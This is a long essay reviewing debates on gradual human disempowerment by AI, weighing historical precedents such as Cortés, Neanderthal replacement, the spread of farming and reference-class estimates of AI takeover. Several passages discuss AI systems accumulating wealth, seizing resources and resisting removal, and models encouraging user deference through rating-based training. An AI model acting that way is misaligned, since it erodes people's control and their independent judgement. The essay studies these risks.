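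Kulveit replied to Davidson that it is hard to invest in a whole economy while technology is transforming it, because much of the growth comes from firms that didn't exist before. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf added that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But a reader pointed out that such rules restrict AIs at least as much as people. The rules therefore mainly favour rich insiders over everyone else.

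Ian Turner, replying to Barnett, asked whether people could earn as good a return as AIs. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose people own 99% of all wealth and AIs own 1%, and that human wealth grows by 10% a year while AI wealth grows by 20%. The two become equal after

ln(99) ÷ ln(1.20 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 53 years

By then people would be about 150 times richer than when they started, but they would own only half of all wealth, and their share would keep falling. If their wealth and the AIs' wealth grew at the same rate, people would keep their 99% indefinitely. Davidson sees no competitive reason for AIs to own wealth, since a person can let an AI invest without supervision and still keep the profit. That seems right as long as the law treats AIs as property and the owner can tell what the AI is doing.

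The law itself is the harder problem. In *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit criticises economists, including Acemoglu and Trammell, for building models on assumptions that AI could break. Most models assume that property is secure, but property is often only a database entry that the state chooses to enforce. Communist and colonial governments have ignored property rights when it suited them.

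Barnett answers that each of us is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, and the law still protects us. Retired people live on savings without fearing that stronger people will take them. Turner doubted that chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up laws to keep humans out of their habitats. People would also have little to fall back on if the laws protecting their property failed, like pensioners who may go hungry without their pensions because they no longer earn a living.

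### Whether people could redesign their institutions

The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of company through which AI agents would operate, and argues against the objection that this would speed up human disempowerment. Governments could tax these companies' assets and give the money to people who lost their jobs. Taxes might also distort AIs' behaviour less than people's, because AIs may not want leisure. And people would still elect representatives and regulate AI.

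Davidson suggests making such payments harder to stop. The state could tax AI, give everyone a sum to invest and let them spend only the returns, so that nobody would depend on a new payment each year. Kulveit and his co-authors propose human oversight of important decisions, taxes on AI revenue and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they will want to evade it, and countries without the rule may pull ahead.

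*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a condition for institutions to keep protecting people against an AI that wants their resources:

AI's dependence on people + cost of conflict to the AI > share that people need

Once AI no longer depends on people, institutions must deter conflict with penalties that keep pace with what the AI can produce. A fine that would ruin a company today might be trivial to an economy a thousand times larger. If other AI systems enforce the rules, people must be able to trust those systems instead.

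### Whether aligned AI would be enough

Davidson also doubts that leaders would let themselves lose power if AI were well aligned. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and truthful advisers could warn the dozens of people in charge and help them reach agreements. Because the process would be gradual, people could study it and respond as it happened, with AI's help. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

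Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how large organisations work. The person nominally in charge of a state or company often serves the organisation rather than controlling it. A government's AI would have to be aligned either with the institution, which might then run with no human really in command, or with one leader, which would be close to dictatorship. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't notice this and change the AI's goals.

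One *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that leaders might notice they were losing control and still accept it. Someone might be happy to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI take over, and rivals would then be under pressure to do the same. Short-sighted people would be enough for this to happen, even if the AI made no mistake. Leaders also quite often ignore good advice from humans.

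Ordinary people might object sooner than these scenarios assume. Jedlička criticises the scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse, and not the possibility that society would organise against its own decline. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811–1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička also expects the outcome to vary between the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions are so different.

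This is a gap in the argument, but the examples don't fill it very well. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the revolts were often short-lived and that mechanisation continued. The Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 won limits on the use of AI, but they had leverage because studios still needed scripts. Duvenaud expects mass unemployment to produce more protest than before, and thinks governments might restrict civil liberties for that reason. They could do so because they would no longer need people to move about freely and go to work.

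Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%, counting other AI dangers. But he admits he has no decisive argument that people would eventually lose even a small income, and calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the story. The case for a large loss of influence is much stronger than the case for extinction.

### Competition and outcomes nobody chose

The fear that competition could lead to an outcome nobody wants is older than today's AI. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) questioned the belief that evolution will keep producing good results because it has produced minds, knowledge and prosperity so far. Traits spread because they help their owners multiply, and we happen to value some of them. Conditions could change so that the traits we value no longer help their owners multiply.

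In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people copy their minds onto computers. To save money, they begin to outsource arithmetic to specialised programs, then language, and eventually decisions about their own lives. Anyone who keeps a complete mind is less efficient and loses business to the rest. The result could be a thriving economy with nobody conscious in it to enjoy the wealth. In another scenario, the workers remain conscious, but competition has removed play, friendship and art, leaving only drudgery.

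Competition doesn't always eliminate luxuries. Peacocks grow extravagant tails because only a healthy bird can support one, and people may dance or throw parties partly for similar reasons. Bostrom did not predict either scenario. He argued that if competition did favour them, the only way to avoid them would be a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. A singleton would also be dangerous if the wrong people or machines controlled it.

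In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the result an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were often sicker and worse fed than foragers, but their greater numbers helped them win fights over territory. Individual foragers may have had good reasons to plant crops, but nobody decided that almost everyone should become a farmer.

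Assadi thinks three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between states, or defences good enough for a community to ignore its competitors. If the future is bound to be evolutionary without any of them, its probability is at least

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

where each p is the chance that one of these conditions holds, given that the ones before it don't. Someone who put each at 50% would have to accept at least a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future. To get below 1%, they would need to put each at about 79%. The weak point is the assumption that competition always wins without these conditions. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than coal or gas, for instance, and Assadi considers this a competitive disadvantage that they have accepted for decades.

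AI could also make it easier for a society to choose which changes it goes through. Human values drift partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, whereas AI systems need not age, and their owners could reset any system whose goals changed. Foragers could not coordinate across continents, so the spread of farming is weak evidence about what a society with such systems could do. It does show that a change can spread across most of the world without anyone agreeing to it.

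### How much people have handed over so far

Kulveit and his co-authors suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. The best data from 2026 are about individuals and come from *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of them, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

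The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Asking for directions would not count, even if the person forgot how to read a map as a result. In one pattern they found, users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner, apparently sent its messages almost word for word, and came straight back for the next one. Some later regretted it and wrote that "it wasn't me".

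Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the combined share of moderate and severe cases rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether it rose because people were relying on AI more or because different people were sending in ratings.

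Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers train their models on human ratings, so they could end up encouraging people to defer to AI by giving them what they like. This is a small example of the process Kulveit and his co-authors describe. However, it concerns private decisions, and people who let Claude write their messages can still change their minds.

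## The view that the precedents say little about AI

Writers have compared AI to farmers, conquistadors and tractors, but a sceptic can object that none of these resembles AI closely enough. People build AI systems, choose what to reward them for and sell them to one another, whereas gorillas did not design humans and the Aztecs did not train Cortés. If that difference matters as much as sceptics think, the history of conquest and extinction is poor evidence about AI, whether that history seems frightening or reassuring.

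### Designed rather than evolved

Humans want land, food and children because ancestors who wanted them left more descendants. The Spaniards brought those drives to Mexico, along with a hope of gold and titles, and the people there had no say in what the Spaniards wanted. An AI system's behavior comes instead from training, which a company chooses in order to make a product that does what customers ask. If a model behaves badly, its developer can retrain it or withdraw it from sale.

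This is the best reason to doubt the precedents, but it is weaker than it seems. Developers choose how to train a model, but they don't choose everything that results. They reward outputs they like and adjust the model to produce more of them, which is closer to breeding an animal than to drawing up a blueprint. Evolution also selected for results. It favoured people who had children, and left them with a desire for sex that they can now satisfy without having children, by using contraception. Zach Freitas-Groff suggests in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* that worries about machine learning plausibly apply to other minds that arose through indirect selection, including animal minds.

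He also points out that many arguments about AI risk are arguments about intelligence in general. If almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to gather resources, clever animals should gather them too, and we can test the idea by checking whether they do. It would be inconsistent to accept the general argument but ignore the evidence from animals.

A long shared history may matter as much as design. According to Freitas-Groff, 62–80% of large animals died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans or their relatives for much longer. He likens the sudden arrivals to a fast AI takeoff. Sceptics can draw some support from the same figures, since AI is developing among the people it might displace. But African animals had hundreds of thousands of years to become wary of humans, while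 people have had only a few years to get used to AI agents.

Researchers still disagree about which comparison fits. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November debate hosted by Patel (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind discussed whether superintelligence would be more like descendants or invaders. They disagreed about how reassuring it is that today's AIs are mostly nice to people. This good behaviour is evidence that training can work, and the Aztecs had no such evidence about Cortés, but it comes from systems that people can still switch off.

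### How the choice of class fixes the answer

Hanson's outside view requires choosing a class of similar past events, and many classes are possible. Freitas-Groff collected six and worked out what each would imply about the first fifty years of superhuman AI. For some he asked how often such events destroyed those they affected, and for others what share of resources the newcomers took.

| Reference class | What he counted | Chance of human extinction | Share of resources AI controls |
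|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Extinctions and land use after humans, other clever animals or invasive mammals appeared | 0–67% (average 6.7%) | Near 0–50% (average 6.0%) |
| Known threats to humanity | Asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and others | 0–0.056% (average 0.005%) | Not estimated |
| Past inventions | Inventions that might have seemed dangerous or revolutionary | 0.6–6.3% (average 3.9%) | 1.3–18% (average 14%) |
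| Governments and companies | Their share of spending, jobs and assets | Not estimated | 4.7–50% (average 20%) |
| AI so far | Reported accidents, and forecasts of automation | 0–0.10% (average 0.07%) | 34–69% |
| Faulty products | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat | Near 0–59% (average 2.3%) | Not estimated |

The average chance of extinction varies from about 1 in 18,500 to about 1 in 15, depending on the class. He combines the classes in different ways and gets a chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and an AI share of resources between 5% and 60%.

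He calls the exercise rough. The last column mixes different quantities, because for inventions it gives the chance that one transforms society. The survey's average of 30.5% for AI's share of the economy must be wrong, because it is below the lowest estimate in that class.

The choice matters just as much within a class. About 67% of the genera of large animals, meaning groups of closely related species, died out after humans arrived. Someone who thinks AI is like humans can therefore start from 67%. But the other great apes are also clever, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that they caused. Great apes make up four genera, including ours, and primates as a whole make up 72. Averaging over each group gives

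67% ÷ 4 ≈ 17%

67% ÷ 72 ≈ 0.9%

All three figures come from the same extinctions, but they range from 50% down to 0.1% depending on whether species or genera are counted. Fossil evidence cannot settle which figure to use, because the disagreement is about what AI resembles. The low figures seem to measure the wrong thing, since chimpanzees never became far more capable than everything around them. But the high figure relies on a single species.

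Past inventions raise a similar problem. None has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff uses a relative of Laplace's rule that adds half a case to each side instead of a whole one. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the chance for the next is

(0 + ½) ÷ (n + 1) = 1 ÷ (2 + 2n)

The formula gives a chance of about 6% if seven past inventions looked threatening, and 0.6% if 81 did. His highest and lowest estimates use roughly these numbers of inventions, so the tenfold difference in risk comes from deciding which inventions a reasonable person might once have feared. The number of extinctions in the formula also has to be zero, because nobody would be alive to do the calculation if one had happened.

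Applying the precedents to a fifty-year period requires a judgement about how fast AI would change the world. Almost nothing would happen in that time if AI changed the world only as fast as early humans did, but the equivalent of all human history could happen if the amount of computation determined the pace. Freitas-Groff gives the two possibilities equal weight.

Critics call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. That is a fair defence. To get a chance of extinction above one half, you have to rely on what humans did to large animals. Manufacturers also recall more than half of car models, but a recall is not comparable to extinction. Only two classes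 in the table, AI so far and known threats such as asteroids, have an average below 1 in 1,000, and neither includes a newcomer more capable than people.

His most surprising finding, that AI is much more likely to take control of resources than to cause extinction, is less well supported. In the class he trusts most, newly capable species, the averages for the two outcomes are almost equal. The gap comes largely from other classes, such as governments and companies, which consist of people.

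### A list of cases that went badly

A catalogue published in 2026 uses history differently, collecting examples without calculating a rate. It lists thirteen ways superintelligent AI could go wrong and pairs each with past harms. For the danger that a more capable agent takes over, it cites the Norman conquest of England, the Bolsheviks, invasive species and Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges. For the danger that agents with very different goals all seek power, it cites revolutionary parties, the Jesuits, the US Department of Homeland Security and cancer. The aim is to show that fears about AI extend patterns people have already seen.

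Suppose a list of precedents contains 20 takeovers by a more capable newcomer. Newcomers took over 80% of the time if history contained 25 comparable encounters, but only 1% of the time if it contained 2,000. The list would be the same in both cases, so we can't use it to judge how worried to be.

The historical record is more mixed once the missing cases are included. A few weeks before the Normans won at Hastings in 1066, the English defeated another invader, Harald Hardrada of Norway. George Washington led a successful revolution and then gave up command of the army. The US Civil Aeronautics Board controlled air fares for four decades, but Congress stripped it of its powers and closed it in 1985.

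Data on invasive species support the same point. The catalogue mentions rats on oceanic islands and brown tree snakes in Guam, which were disastrous for native animals. Freitas-Groff takes a more general estimate from research on island birds. Each introduced species of predatory mammal raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. On an island with 100 bird species, that is less than one expected extinction per predator species. Introduced plant-eaters did not raise the birds' risk.

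Some entries also fit the pattern poorly. The catalogue includes Napoleon, Julius Caesar and Bismarck as strategists whom their rivals could hardly stop. But coalitions defeated Napoleon twice, senators murdered Caesar, and a young emperor dismissed Bismarck in 1890. The catalogue does say that stopping such people took extreme effort, but if both victory and defeat support the pattern, the examples do little to test it.

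The catalogue is better evidence about how things go wrong than about how often they do. Its most useful example is cancer. A tumour diverts the body's blood supply and evades the immune system, which shows that something can seize resources and resist removal without ambition or malice. This counters the claim that an AI would need human-like greed to be dangerous. The comparison between AI and the Jesuits, who sought positions as tutors and confessors to kings, is weaker because the two seem alike only when described in very general terms.

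A fairer test would choose cases by a rule before checking how they ended. For example, it could cover every trading company that a European government chartered in the seventeenth century. That list would include the East India Company, but also the Company of Scotland, whose colony in Panama collapsed within two years.

### AI as a normal technology

Some sceptics reject the comparison with conquerors and species and compare AI with earlier technologies instead. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor take this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" and compare it with electricity and the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that normal does not mean mundane or predictable.

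The theory divides the arrival of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Building a better language model is invention, using it to make a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In World Bank slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and a later stage in which people and organisations adapt.

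New technologies usually take longer to spread than to invent. Thomas Edison's first power station in New York opened in 1882, but American factories didn't get most of the benefit of electricity until the 1920s, after owners had rearranged them around small electric motors. A better motor would not have sped this up much. A hospital or court that adopts AI similarly has to check the AI's work, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If AI spreads this way, people will have time to adjust, and no single system will suddenly overtake everyone else.

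Individuals have adopted AI much faster than factories adopted electricity. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians, describes how people are fitting AI into their lives as so normal that it is boring. But asking a chatbot for a recipe requires no institution to change, so quick personal adoption is weak evidence about how soon hospitals will hand decisions over to AI.

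Narayanan (2026) gives the latest version of this view in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers. He compares AI in scale to the Industrial Revolution and expects jobs to change radically. He thinks his framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly. He takes that possibility seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

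That condition matters because most of the frightening precedents are cited as evidence about the world after such a discontinuity. In the debate that Patel hosted, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AIs better than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Even Erdil's figure leaves a substantial chance that the framework will stop applying within a few years.

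Critics of the normal-technology view think it depends on what AI will be unable to do. theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will be able to do everything a person can, but better. If it will, the claim that no jobs will remain for people is almost a tautology. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that opposing worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

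This criticism is partly unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, since an organisation may be slow to adopt a system that could do all its work. But slow adoption only helps if people use the time well. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slow spread through institutions, so the normal-technology view does not rule it out.

### The harm that normal technologies did

Another reply is that AI is a normal technology and that this is alarming, because normal technologies have also done harm. Farming left many early farmers in worse health and led to larger settlements, which brought epidemics, rulers and bigger wars. Early writing helped officials collect taxes long before most people could read. Iron improved weapons as well as ploughs. In industrial Manchester in the 1840s, life expectancy at birth was under 30, compared with about 40 in England as a whole.

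On this account, farming was bad for ordinary people for thousands of years and industry for about a century, even though their descendants benefited. The reply's author expects something similar from AI, perhaps over a much shorter time. If superintelligence exists by 2040 and people broadly welcome the result, the author would still give odds of two to one that they will agree there was a period when AI clearly did more harm than good.

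The catalogue's selection problem also applies here. The author asked ChatGPT for the list of transformative technologies, and then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had at first harmed most of the people it affected. The author admits that the second question was leading. Readers also objected that some of the harms were not new, because large cities had been unhealthy since Roman times and children had always worked.

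Unlike the catalogue, the reply looks for exceptions, such as vaccines, sanitation, refrigerators and washing machines, which helped people almost immediately. It argues that they did so because they meet people's needs directly, while technologies that change production or coordination tend to strengthen those who already have power. AI does both, since it can help a patient understand a diagnosis and help a government watch its citizens. The record of normal technologies therefore gives no general reason to expect a smooth transition.

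It also does not contradict Narayanan, who compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and does not claim that adapting will be painless. The harms on this list are mostly hardship, disease and oppression, and many societies recovered from them. They are a reason to worry about how people will fare during a major change, but they are much weaker evidence that AI will take control.

### Possibility and probability

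People who cite the frightening precedents often make the more modest argument that a past case can prove something is possible even if it can't show how likely it is. Cortés's conquest is enough to refute the claim that a small force can never take over a large society, however many other expeditions failed.

The defence is sound, but it refutes only the general claim that small forces never defeat large societies. That claim can't be used to show that no AI could take over the world. The conclusion might still be true for another reason, such as an AI's need for power stations that people control. Cortés's conquest can't settle whether that need would prevent a takeover, because his soldiers didn't depend on electricity.

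Ruling out an impossibility can still change an estimate a good deal. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that small forces can never win. If they can, you give an AI that tries to take over a 20% chance of succeeding. Your overall estimate is

0.1 × 20% = 2%

Learning about Cortés removes the 90% and raises your estimate tenfold, from 2% to 20%. But the 20% was your own judgement about AI, and someone who had used 1% instead would end up with 1%.

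Freitas-Groff thinks reference classes are a little more useful than this. He argues that they show AI risk is not a "Pascal's mugging", an argument for acting on a minute chance of an enormous loss. His figures support that claim if AI belongs with capable species or dangerous inventions, but not if it belongs with asteroids, for which his average chance of extinction is tiny.

Precedents can also refute claims of certainty. African elephants are a counterexample to the claim that a more capable species always wipes out the others. The Mapuche held off a better-armed empire for centuries, so a society facing such an enemy does not always lose quickly.

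## How earlier populations were replaced

Hanson thinks large parts of the old world took off together in each transition, while one of his critics thinks a small group started each one and took over. Geneticists can now test this, because bones can keep traces of DNA for tens of thousands of years. The critic is mostly right about ancestry in Europe, since a few incoming populations supplied most of later Europeans' DNA. But the replacements usually took centuries or millennia, and some of the earlier people's DNA survived because they had children with the newcomers.

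### Neanderthals and modern humans

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. Modern humans reached Europe more than 45,000 years ago, so the two overlapped there for at least 5,000 years, according to *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024). The overlap in any one region was probably shorter. *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap* (Djakovic, Key and Soressi, 2022) estimates 1,400 to 2,900 years for France and northern Spain, which is more than 50 generations even at the low end.

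Modern humans and Neanderthals also interbred. Sümer and colleagues trace the Neanderthal DNA that all non-Africans share to a single period of mixing 45,000 to 49,000 years ago. This DNA makes up 2–3% of the ancestry of people outside Africa today.

Interbreeding seems to have passed DNA mostly from Neanderthals to modern humans. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, looked for recent modern human ancestors in Neanderthals who had lived alongside modern humans. Each generation shuffles the chromosomes, so the more recent an ancestor is, the longer the stretches of DNA inherited from them. The longest stretch they found that might be modern human DNA was less than half the length they would expect from recent mixing. Geneticists now have this kind of data for 16 Neanderthals from the last 10,000 years or so of the species,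 and none had a recent modern human ancestor. By contrast, all 13 modern humans sequenced from the same period carried Neanderthal DNA, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor only 4–10 generations back.

The children of Neanderthals and modern humans may usually have grown up among modern humans, or may have been less healthy or fertile. In either case, Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*, estimate from simulations that under 0.8% of contacts between the two groups produced fertile offspring.

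There is little evidence of how often modern humans and Neanderthals fought. At Goyet, a cave in Belgium, someone butchered and apparently ate several unrelated Neanderthal women and two children. We can't tell from the cut marks whether modern humans or other Neanderthals did it.

Many early modern humans in Europe disappeared too. The people whom Sümer and colleagues studied, from Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia, belonged to a population of only about 300 that left no detectable descendants. The last Neanderthals had themselves replaced earlier Neanderthals. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026) traces most of them to an expansion from southwestern France about 65,000 years ago. Small groups of both Neanderthals and modern humans evidently died out quite often, so a group's disappearance is weak evidence that its successors were more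 capable.

### Replacement by migration and chance

Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, asked whether modern humans needed any advantage at all. Their model divides the world into Africa, where modern humans live, and Europe with the Levant, where Neanderthals live. It works as follows:

1. Each area has room for a fixed number of bands.
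2. At each step, one band dies out at random.
3. A copy of another band, also chosen at random, takes its territory, whichever species it belongs to.
4. Now and then a band from Africa arrives in Europe and may take an empty territory there.

Neither species is better at surviving, but more modern humans can arrive from Africa if those in Europe die out, while nobody can replace the Neanderthals. With migration in only one direction, Neanderthals must eventually disappear, however rarely newcomers arrive.

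Suppose Europe has room for 100 bands. All bands have the same prospects, so a newly settled band has a 1 in 100 chance that its descendants will eventually hold every territory. If 500 bands settle one after another, and each attempt ends before the next begins, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Neanderthals could have won if they had also migrated into Africa. When bands of both species are equally likely to migrate, the odds in favour of modern humans are roughly

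(bands in Africa ÷ bands in Europe)²

If Africa has ten times as many bands, the odds are about 100 to 1. The advantage grows with the square of that ratio because the larger area sends out more migrants, and they have fewer bands to displace when they arrive.

Kolodny and Feldman tested the model by comparing how long its replacements take with the archaeological record. They assumed that the species overlapped for 12,000 years, counting the Levant, and that Europe held 5,000 people in bands of 50. Under these assumptions, chance alone was fast enough if the average territory changed hands at least once every 500 years or so. With the shorter overlap of 5,000 years, the same arithmetic requires territories to change hands at least every 200 years or so, or about 12% of them per generation. This is within the range of 2–30% that Kolodny and Feldman cite for traditional societies, but those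 were mostly larger groups of settled farmers.

The model therefore shows that the Neanderthals' disappearance doesn't prove that modern humans were superior. It doesn't rule out superiority either, and Kolodny and Feldman think differences between the species very probably affected survival. But they argue that a small advantage would have made little difference in such small populations, where luck matters more.

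The model also suggests that people could lose to AI systems no more capable than themselves if a developer replaced each dangerous system that people shut down. But people can decide whether to build the next system, whereas Neanderthals had no control over migration out of Africa.

### The case for competition

In other simulations, Neanderthals are replaced only if modern humans have an advantage. *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020) modelled both species moving through the changing climate of the last ice age. In the model, Neanderthals died out at a realistic time and place only when modern humans were considerably better at using scarce food. Abrupt climate changes mattered in some regions, particularly northern Europe, but they did not explain the extinction as a whole, since Neanderthals had already lived through hundreds of thousands of years of ice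 ages.

*Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (2023) makes the related argument that how long the two species could coexist in a region depended on how many grazing animals it could support. There is also some archaeological evidence that Homo sapiens had an advantage. Population densities in many parts of Europe rose two- to tenfold during and after the replacement, and tools became more complex. Kolodny and Feldman reply that new surroundings and contact between the species could have caused these changes, so the changes might be a result of the replacement rather than its cause.

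Neanderthals may also have died out because there were too few of them. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, found that inbreeding, bad luck and the difficulties of life in very small groups, such as finding a mate, might have been enough to cause their extinction even without competition. The new genomes weaken the case for inbreeding. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no sign that the parents of their best-preserved Neanderthal were close relatives, and harmful mutations were no more common in late Neanderthals than in early ones.

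The same genomes make it hard to believe that modern humans mainly absorbed the Neanderthals. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) describes how small groups of newcomers could repeatedly join Neanderthal communities until little Neanderthal DNA remained. If this had happened widely, some of the last Neanderthals should have had recent modern human ancestors. None of the sixteen individuals had such ancestors, though the sample is small.

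Low numbers, repeated migration and competition for food probably all contributed to the replacement. The most relevant question for AI is how much better modern humans had to be, and it remains open. Results from these models range from no better to considerably better.

### Moving people and copied ideas

Farming can reach a new region when farmers move there or when local foragers learn from their neighbours. Archaeologists may find the same crops and pots in both cases, but the DNA differs because migrating farmers bring their own ancestry, while foragers who learn to farm keep theirs. Marriage between the groups similarly produces farmers with some forager ancestry.

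Farmers from western Anatolia and the Aegean began to spread into Europe about 8,600 years ago, moving about 1 km a year on average. In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) simulated this spread on a map of Europe. Simulated foragers who lived near farmers had some chance each year of learning to farm. LaPolice and colleagues then looked for the rate of learning at which the simulation best matched the DNA of 618 people from the period.

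The farmers' share of ancestry was above 75% throughout Europe, and fell by about 7.6 percentage points for every 1,000 km from where farming began. A very low rate of learning fits this pattern best, with only about one in 1,000 farmers at the edge of the farmed area converting a forager to farming in a typical year. If nobody learned and all the forager DNA came through marriage instead, both partners came from the same group in more than 98% of couples. Farming evidently spread across Europe because farmers had children and moved, with few locals joining them at first.

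If foragers had learned farming about five times as often, farming would have advanced at nearly the same speed, but the newcomers' DNA would not have spread across Europe. When a forager at the edge of the farmed area takes up farming, their children farm too and help to settle the next stretch of land, so the share of local ancestry grows as farming spreads farther.

Few locals learned to farm in time, which undermines Hanson's estimate that only 20–50% of later Europeans descended from the invading farmers. But it supports his explanation, because even a small amount of shared knowledge could have saved a large part of the old population.

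In the Near East, by contrast, several genetically distinct groups took up farming in the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from Egypt to the Persian Gulf, and local foragers in central Anatolia became farmers themselves. Large parts of the old population there do seem to have grown together, as Hanson claimed.

### How foragers joined the farmers

By the time farming was well established, European farmers had about 80% farmer and 20% forager ancestry, according to *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* (2026). The foragers' share had grown over time. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) compared six accounts of how this happened with DNA from 67 people who lived between Anatolia and central Europe. In the best-matching account, which had a probability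 of 77%, the groups hardly mixed when farmers first arrived, then mixed more in each place over time.

The increase lasted about 1,750 years on average, though the estimate is imprecise. Farmers were about five times as numerous as foragers. The simulations also suggest that the two groups competed for only about a fifth of the resources each used, perhaps because farmers settled on good soil where few foragers lived. This may be why the two could live near each other for thousands of years in some places.

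A violent period began in central Europe about 7,000 years ago, when people left mass graves and abandoned many settlements. The victims in the best-known massacres were farmers, and other farmers probably killed them. Forager ancestry increased after this crisis. Tsoupas and colleagues suggest that the fall in the number of farmers may have increased the foragers' genetic contribution.

Forager ancestry was higher east of a line from the Black Sea to the Baltic, and LaPolice and colleagues found slightly more learning in southern Europe than in the north. Farming did not reach Denmark until about 5,900 years ago. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (2024) reports that incoming farmers largely replaced the foragers there, and that people with ancestry from the grasslands north of the Black Sea later largely replaced the farmers.

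Tsoupas and colleagues' 2026 paper compares the two replacements in Europe. It estimates that about 5% of contacts between foragers and farmers passed forager DNA to the farmers, while under 0.8% of contacts between Neanderthals and modern humans produced fertile offspring. The farming figure could be from 0.2% to 18%, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But foragers and farmers were the same species and could have healthy children together, which gave foragers a much better chance than Neanderthals of leaving descendants.

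### The Bantu expansion

In Africa, speakers of Bantu languages, many of them farmers, spread from the west of the continent over most of its southern half during the last 4,000 to 5,000 years. They reached southern Africa between 1,200 and 2,000 years ago, according to *Migration and Interaction in a Contact Zone*. The languages spread mostly because their speakers moved, whereas Latin spread in the Roman Empire partly because local people adopted it. Li, Schlebusch and Jakobsson (2014), in *Genetic variation reveals large-scale population expansion and migration*, used genetic differences among living Africans to confirm that people from West Africa had moved across the continent.

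Bantu speakers mixed with local people to varying degrees. *Migration and Interaction in a Contact Zone* examined DNA that passes only from mothers to children in more than 900 Bantu speakers from Angola, Zambia, Namibia and Botswana. Most of the groups were very similar, and the differences came mainly from how much local ancestry each had. Zulu and Xhosa speakers also adopted click sounds from neighbouring Khoe and San peoples, who herded or foraged.

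Bantu speakers expanded in a series of movements, sometimes over land that earlier Bantu speakers had settled. *Whole genomes from Angola and Mozambique inform about the origins and dispersals* (2023) dates mixing between Bantu speakers and Khoe and San peoples in southern Mozambique to about 1,300 years ago. Most of the mixing in South Africa and southern Botswana came 550 to 700 years later. Khoe and San communities still live in southern Africa.

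### Bronze Age Britain

Britain's first farmers built long barrows and the earliest parts of Stonehenge, but contributed little to the ancestry of later Britons. New people arrived from mainland Europe around 4,500 years ago with a distinctive style of pottery, the bell beaker. Geneticists commonly estimate that about 90% of the island's ancestry was replaced within a few centuries.

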